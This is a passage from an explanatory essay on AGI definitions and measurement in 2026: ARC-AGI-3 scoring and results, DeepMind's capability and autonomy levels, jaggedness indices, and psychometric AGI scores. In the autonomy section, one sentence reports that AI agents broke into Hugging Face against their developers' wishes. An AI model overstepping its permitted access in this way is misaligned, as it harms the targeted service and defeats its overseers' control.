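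Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, made a bolder claim that October in the magazine *Noema*. They compared language models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was far less powerful than any modern phone but was already general-purpose. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, unlike a calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. He treats breadth alone as enough for AGI, but many definitions also require competence, and GPT-3 would fail those.

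In February 2026, four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that language models also had the competence. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they required both breadth and depth and considered three tiers of evidence. The first includes basic literacy and conversation good enough to pass the Turing test, in which a person exchanges messages with a machine and a human and tries to tell them apart. The second includes winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues thought the best models had reached the first two tiers, which is more than people usually have to do to be considered intelligent.

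They also denied that general intelligence requires autonomy. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering correctly whenever consulted but never starting anything itself. They dismissed the requirement of a body as a bias in favour of humans, since Stephen Hawking was intelligent even though he could hardly move.

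The philosopher Daniel Story noticed a problem with this reply. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do. If guiding a hand round a strange kitchen is one of those tasks, the bias is already in their definition. They could leave such tasks out, but they would then be claiming less than they first appeared to.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus objected that Chen and colleagues had confused high scores with general intelligence. A benchmark isolates a skill under controlled conditions, developers can train models to do well on it, and similar answers can come from very different processes. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to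 withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident ratings.

The experiment shows a real weakness that matters to anyone who relies on a model's judgment. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are less convincing when they say that claims like Chen's weaken the original meaning of AGI. They cite Legg and Hutter for that meaning, but Legg and Hutter's formula counts only the rewards an agent collects and ignores how it works inside. Quattrociocchi and colleagues have more historical support on autonomy, which Goertzel did include in 2007. Their statement that models struggle with long tasks is outdated, as METR's November time horizons show.

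### ARC-AGI-3

A test that nobody can rehearse is a better answer to the complaint about benchmarks. Chollet's 2019 puzzles were an attempt at one, but they came with worked examples. The third version has no examples or instructions. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, describes it as a set of games that use no language or outside knowledge. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid, tries some actions, and has to work out what they do and what the goal is. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones in harder ways. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games from the public.

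*Schema* (2026) gives the scoring rule, which rewards a player for learning quickly as well as for finishing. If a game has L levels and the player completes the first k, the score is the smaller of

A = (1 + 2 + … + k) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + L)

and

B = [sum over completed levels of l × min(1.15, (h/a)²)] ÷ (1 + 2 + … + L)

where l is the number of the level, h is how many actions people typically needed for it, and a is how many the player used. Suppose a system completes four of a game's five levels. At the human pace it scores 10/15, or 67%. With twice as many actions as people, each level counts for a quarter as much, and the score falls to 17%. With ten times as many, it is 0.7%.

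People with no special training could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 records of the two models playing the games. They scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often identified what an action did but not how it helped solve the game. They also mistook unfamiliar games for ones in their training data, such as Tetris or Breakout.

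Anthropic's Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character, an error that didn't prevent it from passing the level. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept acting on the same theory until the end. In a test of general ability, this counts heavily against the model, because it passed the first level without learning anything it could use on the second.

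Six months later, the scores were very different. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, scored 62.7% with one setup and 99.9% with another. With the second setup, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation, recording where objects were and the order in which moves had to be made. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

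The two scores come from the same model with different software around it. On the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. The Decoder explains that its reasoning is lost after each action, which had held OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 7.8%. OpenAI complained about this in August. The second setup uses OpenAI's features to preserve the hidden reasoning between actions and condense long records.

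The setup made more difference than the model's reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapted setup, 34 points more than at maximum effort on the standard one. Many people, including The Next Web's own reporters, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the setups differed. The rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% on the standard setup is still very large.

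ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and that memory would not normally be counted as outside help. ARC Prize also gave Astra the further help of writing and running its own programs, which it used to build maze solvers and models of moving guards. The people in the trials had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its software.

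*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup in November. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC Prize warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's own ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. The contest used different games, so the score is not directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's. But it suggests that a system built for these games can score well even if it can do nothing else.

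Astra was also more expensive than the human players. Its 99.9% score cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they tried. This expense does not count against Astra under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which considers information but not money. His definition does include the vast amount of text and practice that went into Astra before its first game, which a score based only on actions within the game omits.

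### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended his briefing on Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he thought OpenAI had reached AGI but left others to decide for themselves. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but said "it hasn't played out like that at all".

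Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without defining the term. He had announced AGI twice before, according to Eva Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). On one of those occasions, in March, he defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. He had a lot to gain. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and had sold it the chips that trained Astra. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

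Information Age quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", although he also thought it was more or less here. It also quotes Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, who was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

Investors were not very excited either. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that if markets expected AI to greatly speed up economic growth, real interest rates would rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Astra hardly moved those rates. This suggests that investors don't expect AI to transform the economy soon, but it is weak evidence about how many kinds of task Astra can do, because a general system might still be expensive or slow to spread.

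The most systematic response came from the AGI Society, which is behind the annual AGI conference. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. The society therefore compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years, including the coffee test, the robot student test and the employment test. It also collected Astra's results on current benchmarks:

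| Benchmark | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | using a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | professional work | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | working through a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | automating business tasks | 41.4% |

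Nobody had given Astra several of the older tests, so for the Turing test the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. GPT-4.5 had passed in March 2025, when judges took it for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans.

The comparison suggests that Astra is very broad but uneven in depth, with scores ranging from almost perfect to less than half marks. Much of what researchers once proposed as proof of AGI remains untested. The society has spent years promoting ideas of AGI more ambitious than a chatbot, so it might be slow to accept that a company had built AGI first, but anyone can check its table.

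Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar and mastering a new video game within hours. Few people could write such a screenplay, which illustrates Chen and colleagues' complaint that critics demand more of machines than of people. Still, the list has the advantage that Marcus and Brundage wrote it in advance.

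### Learning, memory and originality

Some critics accept that the models have broad abilities but object to how they acquire them. Joscha Bach, a longtime AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. In his view, it would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better.

Chen and colleagues had answered this kind of objection by pointing out that someone who takes ten years to become a chess master plays just as well as someone who takes one. For many practical purposes, only the skill matters. But Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent, and the difference matters in practice when a task comes with little data, as when a new employee learns an unusual filing system from a colleague in an afternoon. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that models are getting much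 better at this kind of learning, at least when the rules are simple and feedback is immediate.

A second gap is that a model normally loses whatever it works out during a task unless the surrounding software saves it, because its parameters stay fixed after training. Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that a model able to learn continuously might be the real AGI. Brockman replied that it does not matter whether a system stores memories in its parameters or in written notes, as long as it adapts to the person using it. He was surprised by how much models could already do with simple notes.

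The ARC-AGI-3 results support him up to a point. Without any change to its parameters, Astra scored 62.7% with only notes, and got a nearly perfect score when it could also keep its earlier reasoning. But a game is short, while an experienced nurse or mechanic draws on thousands of cases, including much that is hard to put into words. Nobody has shown that a file of notes can do the same job, so critics can still fairly ask for continual learning.

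The complaint that AI lacks originality has held up less well. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had argued earlier in the year that when AI solved open mathematical problems, it was mostly recombining known techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them. Lack of attention cannot explain why the Navier–Stokes problem stayed open. OpenAI disclosed an AI-generated proof for this Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow in September.

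An unreleased model, more capable than Astra, produced the proof. The AGI Society points out that Astra formalised and checked it, and that several systems together may be able to do something that none of them can do alone. Goertzel may therefore have been right about the model he was using, but it is now hard to argue that AI in general lacks originality in mathematics. Originality was always a strange requirement for AGI, because most people never make an original discovery and nobody thinks their intelligence is narrow.

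Marcus's remaining doubt is about reliability. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the model a genuine advance and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the games, as he had long argued AI systems should. But he wrote that nobody knew how well this would work in open-ended tasks where no program can check the answer. Most benchmarks in the society's table have answers that somebody can check, so they cannot settle this question.

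### A destination that blurs at close range

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues that AGI was a vague but useful term, even though these arguments might suggest it never meant anything. He compares it to the destination of a family's road trip from New York to Los Angeles. For the first two thousand miles, nobody needs to define "Los Angeles", because every reasonable definition gives the same directions. Near the end, the family starts to argue about whether they mean the city limits, the beach or a particular street, because the directions now differ. By this analogy, arguments over the definition of AGI are a sign that it is close.

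In 2007 the vagueness of "general" did no harm, because Deep Blue was far from AGI by any definition. In 2026 people who agree about Astra's scores disagree about what to call it, as one would expect from Irving's argument. The argument is also a good answer to anyone who treats this disagreement as proof that nothing important has happened.

The comparison assumes that the things people mean by AGI lie close together, like the neighbourhoods of a city, but some of them turned out to be far apart. By Agüera y Arcas's standard, AGI arrived with the first large language models, around 2020. Chen and colleagues announced it in February 2026 and Brockman in September, while Bach and Marcus think it has not arrived. A model that can do research-level mathematics has not yet been tested on making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Six years of uncertainty about the date is too much for anyone who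 planned to start taking precautions when AGI arrived. OpenAI slowed Astra's release because of a single ability, hacking, without waiting for agreement on the term and before Brockman invited reporters to decide whether the model was AGI.

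## Scales and profiles in place of a yes-or-no verdict

Whether Astra is AGI is a yes-or-no question. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several more detailed ways to describe a system. Some place it on a scale with several levels, and others draw up a capability profile with a separate score for each ability.

### Depth and breadth on a grid

The best-known scale comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compared nine existing definitions of AGI and found that some ignored how well a system does its tasks. They therefore rate depth and breadth separately. Depth has six levels, while breadth has only two values, narrow and general. Their examples date from September 2023:

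| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
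| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill. To be Competent at writing English, for example, a system must do at least as well as half of the adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the highest one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so Morris and colleagues put it at Level 1, "Emerging AGI". AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, outperforms the best scientists at that one task, so it is narrow but at Level 5.

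A calculator also beats everyone at its one task, so depth alone would put it at Level 5 too. Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0 because they do not count it as AI. That seems inconsistent with their principle that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works.

The grid clearly shows why people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, match Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard to Emerging AGI, Legg's own to Competent AGI, and the OpenAI charter's to Exceptional AGI.

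The scale is less good at measuring breadth. Its last two columns are headed "narrow" and "general", with no steps between them. Morris and colleagues did not propose a set of tasks for deciding which systems count as general. They said only that the share of tasks a system must pass would probably be very high but below 100%, so nobody can look up whether Astra has reached Competent AGI.

An overall level can also hide differences in ability that matter for risk. Morris and colleagues point out that a system might become very good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning, which could be dangerous. The grid would still give that system a single level, based on its performance on most tasks.

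### Autonomy on a separate scale

Morris and colleagues kept autonomy out of the grid and gave it six levels of its own:

- **0, no AI:** a person does everything.
- **1, tool:** a person controls the task and uses AI for routine parts, such as checking grammar.
- **2, consultant:** AI does substantial work when a person asks, such as summarising a set of documents.
- **3, collaborator:** a person and an AI system work as equals, as when a chess player trains with a program.
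- **4, expert:** AI leads the work, and a person gives guidance or does some of the parts.
- **5, agent:** AI works fully autonomously.

More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still choose which level to use. For example, a driving examiner would want a car that cannot drive itself, even if other cars could drive themselves everywhere. Separating capability from autonomy improves on definitions of AGI that require autonomy, because it lets people discuss a very capable system that only gives advice.

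The scale was less successful as a forecast. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become likely only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, and their description of Level 5 assumes that the agent behaves as people want and knows when to consult them. Developers gave agents a great deal of freedom to act before either condition was met. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had this freedom and did not behave as their developers wanted. The scale has no obvious place for a system that people allow to act alone before they have good reason to trust it.

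### Where "jagged" comes from

Researchers often call a capability profile jagged if it has very high and very low scores side by side. The word comes from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues published in a journal in 2026 as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The experiment compared consultants with no AI, consultants with GPT-4, and consultants with GPT-4 and brief training in how to use it.

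About half of the consultants worked on ideas for a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The others had to solve a business problem using company figures and interviews. The researchers meant the two assignments to be about equally hard for a person, but tested them beforehand to make sure that GPT-4 did well on the first and needed human guidance on the second.

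| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the shoe tasks (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Correct answers to the business problem | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Rated coherence of the business answers | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

With GPT-4, the quality of the consultants' work on shoes rose by 30% to 34%. They also completed about 12% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster. On the business problem, they gave wrong answers more often, but those answers seemed more coherent, so a manager who judged the reports by how well they read would have preferred the less accurate group.

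The consultants were working in their own field and still could not tell when GPT-4 would make their work worse. Brief training did not help. The trained group had the lowest share of correct answers, though the difference between it and the untrained group using GPT-4 could be due to chance. Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the term "jagged technological frontier" for the boundary between tasks where AI improves people's work and tasks where it makes their work worse. They chose tasks on both sides, so their experiment shows that the boundary existed but not how often a consultant would cross it in a normal week. The experiment also measured people using GPT-4, and later models have moved the boundary.

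### Jagged compared with people

Nobody is equally good at everything, so a profile needs some standard of evenness before anyone can call it jagged. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, use people as the standard. If a model's strengths and weaknesses have the same pattern as those of people, they count it as smooth. For each task they calculate

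z = (model's score − average human score) ÷ standard deviation of human scores

and cap the result at 3 in either direction, so that one extraordinary ability does not swamp the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores. It is zero if the model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount on every task.

Their worked example uses a mathematics competition, the AIME, and the visual puzzles of the first ARC test. People who took the competition scored 6.24 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, a z-score of 1.99. On the puzzles, people averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model got 41%, a z-score of −1.02. The model's index was 1.50. The next version, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, and its index fell to 0.91.

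The newer model looks smoother, mainly because it caught up on the puzzles. But the AIME has only 15 questions, so no model can have a z-score above about 2.5 on it, even one that can prove famous open conjectures. Once a model approaches that limit, its index will fall as its weaker abilities improve, even if its real lead in mathematics is growing faster. Morris and colleagues also use different baselines, comparing the model with experts on mathematics and with ordinary people on the puzzles. They offer the calculation only to illustrate the method, and it shows how much the result can depend on the choice of tests.

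### A score out of 100

In October 2025, 33 researchers, including Omohundro, Marcus and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, proposed a broader profile that adds up to one number. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on mental tests and use to design most major intelligence tests. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points:

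| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
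| Long-term memory storage | recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is divided into smaller parts, each with a fixed number of points. GPT-5 scored 7 for reasoning. It earned all the points for deduction, planning and understanding what other people believe, half the points for working out a general rule from examples, and none for adapting to a hidden rule in a card-sorting game.

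These scores describe models from 2023 and 2025. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only those two on the project's website, so the 57% total does not measure what Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 can do.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify the abilities a system must have rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can write new questions and grade the answers, which makes it harder for a company to train its model on the test. But it also means that two careful graders may arrive at different totals.

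The most striking result is GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories. The model could work with a long document in its prompt, but retained nothing from it the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds to such gaps, like pasting weeks of notes into the prompt, or searching the web because the model cannot reliably recall what it knows. They think these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality and become too expensive and unreliable as the notes pile up.

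Brockman's defence of written notes applies here too. One test question asks for a reminder of the user's grocery list, which a model with a good file of notes could give. If only abilities count, that model should get the points. If notes are not enough for work that builds up over months, the test should include such work, and a grader should not mark a system down just for using notes.

### Making the gaps count

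An ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this can mislead, because a system could score 90% while having no long-term memory at all. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, responds by changing how the scores are combined. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, the formula is

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

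The number p controls how far a high score can compensate for a low one. GPT-5's scores of 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3 give the following results:

- With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. The scores add up to 57, so the result is 5.7 out of 10, or 57%.
- With p = 0.5, each score is replaced by its square root. The roots add up to 22.15, their average is 2.215, and squaring that gives 4.9, or 49%.
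- As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. One of the scores is zero, so the result is zero.

Fourati's final measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p between −1 and 1. A single zero score would make M(p) zero for every p from −1 to 0, so Fourati replaces zeros with a very small positive number. GPT-5's published total is 58%, but its score is 50% at p = 0.5, 16% for the geometric mean and 24% on the final measure. GPT-4 scores 7% on the final measure.

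The small number matters a lot. The ten scores above have a geometric mean of about 15% if a zero counts as a millionth of full marks, and about 31% if it counts as a thousandth. No test of memory could distinguish a thousandth from a millionth, so part of the result comes from an arbitrary choice.

Fourati also considers a hypothetical later model that scores 3 out of 10 for storing memories and improves at nothing else. The ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 60%, but the geometric mean would jump from zero to 54%. That jump is reasonable if poor memory holds back every other ability, as it would in an employee who forgot each day's work overnight.

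As evidence for the measure, Fourati compares its results with scores on other tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of Chollet's puzzles, and the model's 24% is closer to those scores than its 58% is. GPT-4's 7% is also close to its 6% on a hard reasoning test. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common unit, and two near matches could easily be a coincidence.

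Whether a strength can make up for a weakness depends on the job. A deaf person can translate novels, but someone who cannot form new memories would struggle to run a project. Suppose a deaf adult gets zero for auditory processing and full marks for the other nine abilities. The ordinary average is 90%, the result for p = 0.5 is 81%, and the geometric mean is zero. A measure of general intelligence that can give this person zero is too strict because it treats all ten abilities as equally indispensable.

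### Comparing each ability with a sample of people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, does not combine the scores. Its framework has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic ones at once.

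They propose to measure a system in three stages:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks are private, so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent organisation checks the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample represents the population, except that everyone in it has finished secondary school.
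3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its profile.

A percentile profile is easier to interpret than a score out of 10. If a system is at the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for social cognition, a reader knows roughly how it compares with people on each.

Burnell and colleagues have so far described only imaginary systems, because many of the tests they need do not exist. They found the largest gaps in the available tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In March 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of these five abilities.

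The second stage also raises the question of how much of the surrounding software to count, which is familiar from the dispute over Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use. But if the system can search the internet, a test meant to measure what it remembers about history measures searching instead. Giving the people in the sample the same tools makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

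### What recent profiles look like

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several existing models and finds that their profiles have much the same shape, although some models are better overall. Their strongest abilities include language, social cognition and factual knowledge, while their weakest include planning actions, choosing means to an end and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. So at least some of the jaggedness seems to be common to current models rather than a result of one company's training.

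Nobody has published a full profile of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, on any of these schemes, but three benchmark results from November 2026 give a rough one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports two of them, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports the third, for ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Best score when introduced | Claude Fable 5.2 |
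|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | learning unfamiliar games efficiently | below 1% (March 2026) | 79% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | answering expert questions in many subjects | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2%, with tools |
| Remote Labor Index | completing freelance projects | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% |

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives AI agents real projects that freelancers have done for pay. A project counts as a success if the result is judged at least as good as the human professional's. Fable 5.2 scored roughly twice as high as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which each scored about 21% and were only weeks or months old.

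Each test has its own unit, so these percentages do not mean that Fable is almost twice as good at games as at freelance work. Comparing Fable with people is more informative. Ordinary people can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, so Fable is still somewhat behind them on the standard setup. Hardly anyone could answer three quarters of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, even with a search engine. Professionals still do better than Fable on most freelance projects. Fable therefore knows far more than any one person, but it is less reliable than a professional at turning knowledge into finished work.

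Even the 41.3% is an average, which doesn't show the model's profile. The model might succeed at about two in five projects of every kind, or at nearly all projects of some kinds and none of others. A freelancer who wants to know whether to worry needs the results for their own trade. None of the three tests measures whether the model will remember next month what a client said today, the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero.

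### Which abilities to count

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted all ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and they admit that other weights would be reasonable. The choice of which abilities to list also affects the weighting. Three of their ten abilities concern memory, while Burnell and colleagues treat memory as one faculty out of ten. Averaging GPT-5's three memory scores into one and weighting the resulting eight abilities equally would raise its total from 57% to 65% without any change in what the model can do. Also leaving out speed, which Burnell and colleagues do not count as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware, would raise the total to about 70%.

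Fourati's approach is even more sensitive to the list of abilities. Averaging the three memory scores into one hides the zero and raises the geometric mean from zero to 58%. Splitting abilities up has the opposite effect. When Fourati applied the geometric mean within each ability, GPT-5's score for auditory processing fell from 60% to almost zero, because the model transcribed speech perfectly but got no points for rhythm, rhyme or musical judgment. Many people with a poor sense of rhythm understand speech very well, so a score near zero would misrepresent their hearing.

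The totals still have some use. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights would give it a lower total. People most want a ranking when each model is better at different things, but the totals are unreliable in those cases.

### People as the yardstick

All these schemes compare AI with people. That makes sense for predicting which jobs AI could do, and people are the only clear example of general intelligence. But the comparison can leave out abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention that some AI systems perceive the world with lasers, and that language models take in text directly instead of seeing or hearing it. A list that psychologists made for humans might omit such an ability even if it is important or dangerous.

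A human standard can also set a ceiling. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in 2025, and the AI that solved the Navier–Stokes problem a year later could not score higher. This ceiling is appropriate for judging whether a system is as capable as an educated adult, but the score doesn't measure how far a system exceeds people, which matters to anyone concerned, as Good and Bostrom were, about systems far more capable than humans.

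Human tests may also mean something different when a machine takes them. A psychologist can use a short test of planning because people who do well on it tend to plan well in daily life. Morris and colleagues warn that nobody has yet shown the same for AI models, so a model that scores high on some mental ability may not do well at practical work. The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem by testing the work itself, but it is less useful for explaining why a model failed.

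### The return of the pass mark

Hendrycks and colleagues set AGI at a score of 100%, so their scale still produces a yes-or-no verdict. A system that scores 95% is not AGI, whichever five points it lacks. They say that a full score represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more demanding than having a university degree. Many well-educated adults have forgotten their calculus or cannot clap in time, so they would not meet the definition, even though it is supposed to describe them.

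Burnell and colleagues pay special attention to systems that are above the human median for all ten faculties, though they don't set a pass mark. This level is much harder to reach than that of an average person. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median for all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the real share must be higher, but most people would still fall short on at least one faculty.

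People who announce AGI often choose a lower standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that the claim holds under a definition that counts only task performance, but fails under both the DeepMind levels and the psychometric score. The comparison with a well-educated adult comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who require AI to match that adult at everything rather than outperform them on many tasks.

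A profile without a total avoids this argument, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the profile along with the score. They also list kinds of AI that could matter a great deal before or after AGI. One could engineer and produce a virus that could cause a pandemic, another could carry out complex attacks on power grids or financial systems, and a third could do all the research needed to build better AI. A system could do any of these things and still score zero for musical judgment.

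## Whether one general factor explains AI test scores

If a model's abilities always rose together, someone who knew how good it was at mathematics could predict how good it was at law or hacking, and a separate score for each ability would add little. For more than a century, psychologists have studied whether people's abilities rise together in this way, and researchers have recently applied their methods to language models. Models' scores rise together even more closely than people's do, but the reason is much less clear.

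### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that a single quantity, the general factor or g, explains this tendency. A correlation measures how strong the tendency is, from 0 if there is none to 1 if scores on two tests rise exactly in step. The average correlation between mental tests in people is about 0.45 to 0.50.

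One way to look for such a factor is principal component analysis. Researchers first put the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average score and dividing by the spread of its scores. They then calculate the first component, which is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the difference between test-takers as possible. The second component captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on until there are as many components as tests.

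The size of a component is its share of the variance, a measure of how much the scores differ. If K tests all have the same positive correlation r with each other, the first component's share is

share = [1 + (K − 1) × r] ÷ K

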